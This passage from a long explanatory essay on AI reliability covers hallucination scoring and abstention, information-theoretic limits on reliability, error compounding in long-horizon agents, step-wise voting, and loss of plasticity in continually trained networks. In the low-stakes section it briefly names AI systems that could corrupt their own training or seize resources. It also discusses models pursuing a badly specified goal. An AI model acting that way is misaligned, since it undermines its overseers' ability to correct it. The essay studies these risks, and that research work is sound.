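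When told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question, getting 21.8 percent right and 76.7 percent wrong. The extra guesses added nearly ten wrong answers for each additional right one, so the model had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

The same team also tested a remedy on four stronger models. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent and right answers from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is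 no penalty and be more cautious when there is one. With stated penalties, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Abstention works only as well as a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they answered too often even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. The check doesn't catch a mistake that a model makes twice. About 13 percent of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave after the check were wrong.

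A further objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that users seldom say how much a mistake would matter. A model that follows a stated threshold perfectly may still misjudge which threshold to use when none is stated. The experiment also shows only which version of a model scores higher under each scoring rule. New rules could plausibly lead companies to train models that hallucinate less, but this is untested.

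### Current rates of error and abstention

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to $L = 1$. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best model at the time scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has a net score of 54.

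That leader is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its published scores imply that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly, and gives no answer or only a partial one to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of 46, so it is wrong on about 22 percent. Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

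The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, so a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The rate is 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69 percent for Fable 5.1. The test's questions were chosen to be hard, and even so, only about a quarter of Fable's answers are wrong.

### Requests that leave something out

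So far the question has had a single right answer, but the right answer can also depend on something the user meant and didn't say. For example, a user may ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about mobile phones. Kalai and colleagues leave such hidden context out of their theory. It is central to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026).

Let $X$ be the request and $Y$ the output that the user wants. Majumdar defines the *reliability ceiling* as

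$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y|X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the wanted output before anyone reads the request, and $H(Y|X)$ is what remains afterwards. The difference, $I(X;Y)$, is the information that the request provides. A model that sees only the request can't produce an output with more information about $Y$ than the request contains, so the ceiling applies to models of every size. The gap below perfect reliability has two parts:

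$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The *resolvable* part, $\delta_r$, comes from facts missing from the request, and the *subjective* part, $\delta_u$, comes from matters with no settled answer.

Suppose a shop's system must pick one of 64 verses for a greeting card. There are eight occasions, four languages and two tones, all equally likely, so $H(Y)$ is 6 bits. The request names the occasion, which provides 3 bits and puts the ceiling at 50 percent. The language is in the customer's file and accounts for 2 bits, so $\delta_r$ is 33 percent. The customer will choose the tone on a whim, so $\delta_u$ is the remaining 1 bit, or 17 percent. Reading the file raises the ceiling to 83 percent, and nothing else in the shop's records can raise it. Majumdar proves that, in general, added context can raise the ceiling by at most $\delta_r$, provided that it carries no information about the subjective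 part.

On this basis, Majumdar sorts tasks into three types. In arithmetic and formal proofs, the request alone determines the answer. Factual questions and medical diagnoses have a gap that more information could close in principle. In creative writing and open-ended advice, no information can close the gap, and Majumdar recommends leaving the subjective part to a person.

The ceiling is a share of information, though, not a success rate. With a ceiling of 50 percent, the card system picks the wanted verse only one time in eight, and with 83 percent, half the time. If the customer would be equally happy with either tone, it always succeeds once it knows the language. Majumdar allows for this by treating some outputs as equivalent, such as programs that pass the same tests, but the ceiling then depends on which outputs we count as equivalent.

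A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe the ceiling directly, as Majumdar concedes, so the paper offers indirect evidence from benchmarks. On most writing tests, the top models have nearly equal scores that are well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where their scores are also close, they are near the maximum. This fits the theory, but scores can also be close because the models share a weakness. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge also made similar predictions, but that didn't prove their common error was irreducible.

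Majumdar and Kalai and colleagues also classify ignorance of a birthday differently. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as missing context, and so as part of the error that remains however much training data the model gets (the constant in scaling laws). Kalai and colleagues treat it as estimation error, which shrinks when the training text includes the date. Their description fits better, since a model that has learned the date in training can answer without added context. Majumdar's description does fit a model that has finished training without learning the date, since it can then get the date only from its input.

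### What search tools change

A search tool lets a finished model read facts it never learned. In the birthday example, suppose search finds the right date for nine out of ten of the birthdays the model doesn't know. The share of questions the model can't answer falls from 20 to 2 percent. Over a million questions, it either makes about 20,000 wrong guesses or says "I don't know" about 20,000 times.

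Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they argue that it doesn't eliminate them. If a test gives no credit for abstaining, guessing still has a better expected score whenever the search fails. They derive this from the scoring rule and don't measure how often it happens in practice. They add that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters, where everything the model needs is already in the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some facts aren't written down anywhere.

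Majumdar's theorem is more favourable to search, because extra context can never lower the ceiling. But the ceiling applies to an ideal reader who knows how far to trust each page. A real model may find the birthday of a different person with the same name and confidently report it. When the request is ambiguous, asking the user which person they mean can be more useful than searching again.

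## Agents that act for thousands of steps

An *agent* works towards a goal through a series of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next. For example, it might edit a program, run the tests, read the error messages and edit again. An error rate that would be excellent for answering single questions can make failure almost certain over thousands of actions.

### If any mistake ends the task

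Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of success has fallen to $s$:

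$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps with even odds | Steps with a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore give the illusion that progress is slowing.

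By the same arithmetic, a small irreducible error rate limits how many steps an agent can reliably complete. If half of the 1 percent error per step is irreducible given the agent's inputs and model class, perfect learning can only raise the number of steps it has even odds of completing without error from 69 to 138.

The formula leaves out recovery. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 percent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten in time has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, which gives it even odds of finishing a 693-step task. The formula also leaves out the possibility that one mistake makes the next more likely.

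### Copying an expert

*Imitation learning* trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on recordings of an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded moment as a separate example. But the recordings cover only the situations the expert gets into. Good drivers rarely drift onto the verge, so a policy trained on their driving has hardly any examples of how to get back onto the road.

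In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how much this can cost. If the copied policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow like $\varepsilon T^2$. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and that after its first mistake the policy is lost and gets every later step wrong. It then makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. A policy that always returned to the expert's path at once would make 0.1 and 0.2. (The quadratic growth has to stop eventually, because a run of $T$ steps can't contain more than $T$ mistakes.)

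Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010):

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

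The training data now include the verge. Each round is like one of the rain forecaster's days, with a new batch of situations in place of the weather, so a learner with vanishing regret eventually does nearly as well as the best single policy on all the situations collected. If the expert can undo any one mistake with a loss of at most $u$ steps, the expected loss is roughly $u\varepsilon T$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. With $u = 5$ and the same $\varepsilon$, a 200-step run loses about one step instead of 18.8. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

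It works only if an expert is available to answer questions and somebody can undo mistakes. It also cannot lower $\varepsilon$ below the error of the best policy in the class.

### When the class contains the expert

A language model also imitates experts, in this case the people who wrote its training text. Next-token training is behaviour cloning with log loss, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input it uses to choose the next.

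Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that errors need not grow with length if the class contains the expert's policy. Let $\Pi$ be a finite class of policies and $n$ the number of complete demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

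where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $D_H$ is the *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how much the probabilities of whole runs differ. If every run gets a score from 0 to 1, the learner's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. With 1,024 policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 demonstrations, that is 4.5 percentage points, and the number of steps in a run appears nowhere in the calculation.

The reason is easiest to see when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. A single disagreement with a demonstration then rules out a policy, just as one mistake ruled out a cut when a perfect cut existed. The number of demonstrations needed to rule out a policy depends on the share of runs in which it leaves the expert's path, not on how many steps a run has. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from an error rate per step. Longer demonstrations contain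 more steps to learn from, so the same number of demonstrations gives a lower error rate per step.

But the class $\Pi$ must not grow too quickly with the number of steps. If the learner has to find a separate rule for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ rises with that number, and so does the bound.

### When the expert is outside the class

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no policy in the class matches the expert, next-token training can choose a policy whose error grows in proportion to the horizon, even when the class contains a good policy.

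In an invented example, a robot learns to follow a guide's route through a warehouse and can choose between two policies. Policy A copies the guide perfectly on ordinary days. On the 1 percent of days with a fire alarm, the guide takes another route, and policy A gives the guide's move a probability of only 10 percent at each step. Policy B gives the guide's move a probability of 98 percent at every step on every day.

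The expected log loss per step is $0.01 \times \ln 10 = 0.023$ for policy A and $-\ln 0.98 = 0.020$ for policy B, so training selects B for runs of any length. A run fails if the robot makes any wrong move.

| Steps in a run | Runs that fail under A | Runs that fail under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 87% |

More demonstrations only make the learner more confident in B. As with the coin models of 45 and 95 percent, the better candidate has the higher log loss because log loss penalises rare, confident errors so heavily. A run on an alarm day can fail only once, but its log loss grows with every step.

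Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. The *ρ-estimator*, a statistical method, compares policies in pairs over whole runs and caps the influence of any one run. For 100-step runs in the warehouse, each ordinary day counts about 0.47 in favour of A and each alarm day counts at most 1 in favour of B. The average is 0.45 in favour of A, so the method picks A. In general, at any horizon, the chosen policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most a constant times that of the best policy in the class, plus a term that vanishes with more data.

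### What a computer can achieve in practice

The ρ-estimator has to compare every pair of policies, which is infeasible for a class as large as all the possible settings of a neural network. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore ask whether a faster method could do as well.

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that fits the policy one step at a time has an error larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to the horizon $H$, even with unlimited data. In the construction behind this result, the best policy's error is $2^{-H}$, so for 100 steps even a hundredfold increase leaves an error far too small to notice. The growth under ordinary log loss, by contrast, also occurs when error rates are large enough to matter, as in the warehouse.

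They also study a simple class in which the model weighs a fixed list of features to choose each token. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor nearly constant as the horizon grows. The proof doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$, and it doesn't cover a learner with access to the expert's probabilities, such as a small model learning from a large one. For text with only two symbols, the researchers found that learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time lowers the factor from $H$ to $H/K$, but the data and computing time needed rise steeply with $K$.

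Robots face a similar gap between what the data allow and what a computer can do. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that physically cannot do what the expert does. A humanoid robot may be unable to jump high enough to dunk a basketball, and should learn a layup instead. Because it can't avoid every mistake, it needs to practise to find out which ones are serious.

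The STILE algorithm runs a tournament between policies. It needs few demonstrations, and its error grows only linearly with the horizon, but it also compares every pair of policies. A lower bound from earlier work suggests that some such burden is unavoidable without further assumptions. In tasks of 30 steps, a class of a billion policies can require on the order of a billion queries to the expert or a simulator. So querying the expert, as DAgger does, doesn't solve the problem in general.

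Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. It looks for a scoring rule under which the expert clearly beats the learner, and then improves the learner under that rule by trial and error, starting its practice from chosen situations. With unlimited expert data, the gap to the expert is at most

$$H\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

More practice reduces the second term, and more rounds $n$ reduce the third, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of possible scoring rules. The first term is irreducible for a given class and depends on $\varepsilon_\Pi$, which measures how far the best improvement within the class can fall short of the best improvement possible. The researchers describe this term as linear in the horizon $H$, which is correct if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays constant. But $\varepsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$, which makes the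 term quadratic.

The choice of starting situations mattered a lot in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A barrier blocked the expert's route, so practising from points along that route helped little. With GUITAR, the robot practised from situations it could reach, and this was the only interactive method that solved the maze. However, those situations came from the best policy available to the robot, so the algorithm had a lot of help finding the way.

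### Models that keep a running sum

Sinha and colleagues measured how long language models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

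All but the smallest of the models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Larger models went longer without an error, although the task required no extra knowledge.

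Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone reduces it somewhat. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from next-token training, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but past errors still made them less accurate.

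This is compounding of the kind that Ross and Bagnell described, but it can be prevented. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, but telling a model to check its own answers was not enough.

The researchers then asked for many additions in a single turn and found the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models without written reasoning failed beyond six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. Much of the problem therefore went away with models trained to reason, although these models date from 2025 and a sum is an unusually forgiving task because its parts can be worked out in any order.

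### Half-lives

Real tasks don't have a set number of steps. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes people with relevant expertise, using the geometric mean of their successful attempts. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, the METR researcher gives examples of tasks, from spotting which file probably contains a password (a few seconds) to repairing a neural network with scrambled inputs (about eight hours). Most of the tasks involve software, partly because a program can check the results.

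In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

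People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would put them below 1 percent.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents as well. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted the curve

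$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

in which $k = 1$ means a constant failure rate and $k < 1$ a falling one. Every model had a $k$ below 1, with most near 0.6, and people had 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

For a given 50 percent horizon, a falling failure rate implies lower success on short tasks than a constant rate does. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is one hour, its 99 percent horizon is 52 seconds with a constant rate and about 3 seconds with $k = 0.6$. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve and gives 99 percent horizons 20 times as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

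### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

A footnote in Ord's first paper gives another reason why the failure rate might seem to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It fails on 28 percent of tasks in the first 10 minutes, but between minutes 100 and 110 it fails on only 7 percent of those still going. The failure rate on each task stays constant, but almost all the tasks that last 100 minutes are of the easier kind.

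In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this problem is general. Any curve of the kind fitted in the reanalysis or by METR is compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task, as long as tasks differ enough in difficulty, so measuring the curve more precisely can't rule this out.

Running the same task several times does help. If every task has a constant failure rate, four successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task, whatever the mix of difficulties. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for one success. An analysis that Zhao cites found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so succeeding once on a task little more than twice as long was as hard as succeeding four times in a row on the shorter task.

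One explanation is that the failure rate rises during a task. Zhao's analysis of METR's data found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model, and signs of a rising rate in most of the strongest ones. In the newer data, those signs disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The other explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the first step. Results recorded only at the end of a task can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

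Zhao tested the second explanation with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell further, by 31.5 percentage points, on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

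Both models reason before they answer, so longer tasks can still reduce accuracy when a model reasons, even if reasoning removes self-conditioning. For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss in accuracy came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. The experiment covers two small models and one artificial task, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size on METR's tasks. It does suggest that splitting long tasks at points where something can check the result could make them more reliable.

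### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, an agent can average only about one error per 1.5 million moves.

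Their system, MAKER, made no errors. It gives each move to a separate agent as a small task, so no agent's context fills up with earlier mistakes. It discards answers that show warning signs, and it decides each move by a vote that continues until one answer is $k$ votes ahead.

Voting can eliminate most errors if they are independent. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the wrong answer wins with probability about $(1/99)^k$. With $k = 3$, a million-move run has a 34 percent chance of being flawless. With $k = 4$, the chance is 99 percent, and an average move needs about four votes.

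Voting on each step works much better than voting only on the final answer. An agent that is 99 percent accurate at each step finishes a 100-step task without error 37 percent of the time. If three copies vote on every step, that rises to 97 percent. If each copy does the whole task alone, at least two of the three reach the right result only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than using one copy. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority votes on final answers barely increased the length of the sums that models could do.

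The puzzle suits the method unusually well because a simple rule determines each move and the system can describe the whole situation in a few words. Few office jobs can be divided into steps this neatly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that breaking up a task and cross-checking the parts can bring the error floor close to zero. But MAKER fits the theory only loosely, because the theory assumes that checks are sound and MAKER's votes can be wrong. The theory also doesn't cover open debate between agents, where a message may be persuasive but false.

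### Errors that voters share

The calculations above assume that errors are independent. With three voters who are each wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong with probability $3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3$, or about 0.03 percent. If the voters all misread the same instruction in the same way, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them.

| Errors of the three voters | Error of one voter | Error of the majority | Steps with even odds |
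|---|---|---|---|
| all independent | 1% | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| one fifth shared, the rest independent | 1% | 0.22% | 320 |
| all shared | 1% | 1% | 69 |

In the middle row, adding voters removes the independent errors but leaves the shared 0.2 percent. With a thousand voters, the team still has at best a 50 percent chance of finishing 347 steps. The shared error is irreducible given these voters, and only different information or a different model can lower it.

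Repeated attempts at the same real task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task once will therefore probably fail it again, so simply retrying helps less than the agent's average success rate suggests.

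In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. Earlier sections used these terms for a method retrained on new samples, but here the model stays fixed and only its answers vary. They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

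Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Questions that take longer reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Variance's share was clearly higher in the half of the answers with longer reasoning, though that half was about equally accurate.

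As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so most of the remaining error was variance.

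If most of the error on long tasks is variance, averaging several answers should reduce it. With o4-mini on science questions, averaging $E$ answers cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original value and left the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's error is 0.30, of which 0.20 is variance and 0.10 is bias. Averaging ten answers lowers the total to 0.12, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to about 0.10. Voting can make a consistent mistake more frequent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three answers is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

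Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only when the goal is right. Their tasks had known correct answers, so the experiments could hardly reveal a model that had learned the wrong objective. They acknowledge that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink. The models they tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

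Averaging also needs several attempts from the same starting point. An agent can write ten drafts of an email and compare them, but once it has sent one, it usually can't go back and try another.

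## A deployed system that is retrained as it runs, and mistakes that cannot be undone

After an agent sends a bad email, its developers can use the reply to improve the next thousand emails. Regular retraining can keep the total damage low if every mistake is small, but when a single mistake can ruin everything, retraining after it happens is too late.

### When no few decisions matter much

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions can greatly affect the outcome. The outcome then depends only on the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also excludes situations where an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources.

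The idea separates two difficulties in making AI systems do what people want: finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, and making sure the system behaves well in situations unlike its training. When stakes are low, unfamiliar situations are much less of a problem. The system may handle them badly at first, but its mistakes do little harm before developers can train it on those situations.

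Christiano's target is a total value within $O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$ of what an *aligned* model would achieve, meaning a comparably capable model that does what people want. The symbols have these meanings:

- $T$ is the number of decisions.
- $\rho$ is the most that one decision can change the expected total value, if an aligned model makes all the later decisions.
- $k$ is the delay in learning, counted in decisions. By decision $t+k$, the developers have trained the system on everything up to decision $t$.

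Suppose a shop's system decides on refunds, a wrong decision costs at most \$10, the system learns from each decision 100 decisions later, and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000 = \$1 million, or \$1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is \$10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Over fewer than 10,000 decisions, the bound is above \$10 per decision, which is more than the system could lose. With a delay of $k$ decisions, the bound becomes informative only after $k^2$ decisions, so halving the delay cuts that number to a quarter.

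The factor $k$ is larger than necessary. The shop could run 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets feedback on its last decision before its next turn. The copies' bounds then add up to $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, or \$100,000 for a million decisions. But neither formula helps if a single decision could cost \$10 million, which would raise the original bound to a trillion dollars.

### Where the square root comes from

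Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Write $y_t$ for the system's output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned model's. Now imagine a run in which the aligned model makes every decision, and hand the decisions over to the real system one at a time, starting with the first. Each handover lowers the expected total by the difference between the two outputs at that step, so

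$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\right]$$

The loss at each step now includes all the later effects of the decision made at that step, so the problem resembles the rain forecaster's, with a separate loss each day. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, keeps this kind of sum to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the comparator is fixed.

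Neural network losses are not convex, so for them the argument is only heuristic. Christiano replies that if training can't find the best network, this limits the aligned model as well, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. This reply works only if the aligned model is about as easy to find as a misaligned one. The developers must also be able to estimate $U_t$, although the effects of some decisions may take years to appear.

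Even when each decision has low stakes, thousands of small changes, each too obscure for people to evaluate, could add up to a disaster. To prevent this, the training signal would have to penalise each change, which is why Christiano regards the choice of objective as the main remaining difficulty.

The bound also doesn't count the aligned model's own errors. Suppose 1 percent of receipts are unreadable and even an aligned model gets those refunds wrong. The shop then makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, in addition to those the bound allows.

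### When the best rule keeps moving

A fixed comparator is a low standard if customers keep inventing new tricks, because the best rule for last year's claims may work poorly on this year's. A learner is *tracking* if it keeps adjusting to recent experience instead of settling on one rule. Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued in 2007 that tracking can be better than settling even in a world whose rules never change.

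Suppose a security robot patrols two streets in turn, each with 100 doors, and predicts whether the next door will be locked. Each door has a 90 percent chance of being locked on one street and a 10 percent chance on the other, but the robot can't detect which street it is on. If it always makes the same prediction, it is wrong half the time. If it predicts that the next door will match the majority of the last five, it is wrong about 13 percent of the time, including its mistakes just after it changes streets. If it could detect which street it was on, it would be wrong 10 percent of the time.

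The streets never change, but the part of the world that matters to the robot does. (We could also call "follow the last five doors" a fixed rule with five extra inputs. Whether a system keeps learning depends partly on where we draw the line between its inputs and its memory.)

Khurram Javed and Sutton named the general idea the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't store the best solution and should keep revising an approximate one. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting task as choosing what to take in, keep and discard.

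Some earlier formal versions limit the agent directly, for example by capping its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that such limits can be arbitrary and can remove the benefit of building larger agents. They instead place the agent inside its environment. The environment can run any program, like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. The agent is a program in one finite region of it, so the environment is always larger than the agent.

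In this setting, they show that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but they judge the agent by *interactivity*, an objective that rewards behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from the agent's past experience. This objective favours continued learning almost by design. A thermostat in the same environment could do its job with a fixed rule. The hypothesis is therefore most persuasive for tasks where the agent keeps encountering new and relevant material.

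### Networks that stop learning

Retraining and tracking both require a system that can still learn after years of updates. Neural networks can lose this ability, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. It differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network does badly on old material after learning something new.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The networks classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which can only learn very simple rules, and some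 did worse.

In another experiment, the network had to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same classes, because its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower than a new network's.

A simulated ant-like robot did even worse. It learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and after the first change a standard algorithm performed worse and worse. Even with constant friction, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Its environment was stable, but its changing behaviour kept changing the data it learned from. In the collapsed networks, most units had become *dormant*, meaning they were almost never active.

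These results weaken the low-stakes argument, because the $\sqrt{T}$ bound holds only if updates still work after a million decisions. If a network degraded by long training errs on 5 percent more cases than a new one would, its excess mistakes grow in proportion to $T$. This excess is irreducible under that training method, but another method could remove it with the same inputs and model class. The common solution is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

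### Remedies for loss of plasticity

Dohare and colleagues found that weight decay often helped. So did *Shrink and Perturb*, an existing method that combines it with small random changes to the weights. Their own method, *continual backpropagation*, makes random changes only where they are likely to do little harm:

1. Keep a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output and of the weights that carry this output onwards.
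2. During training, occasionally pick the unit with the lowest score, leaving out units that are still new.
3. Give it fresh random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network has learned.

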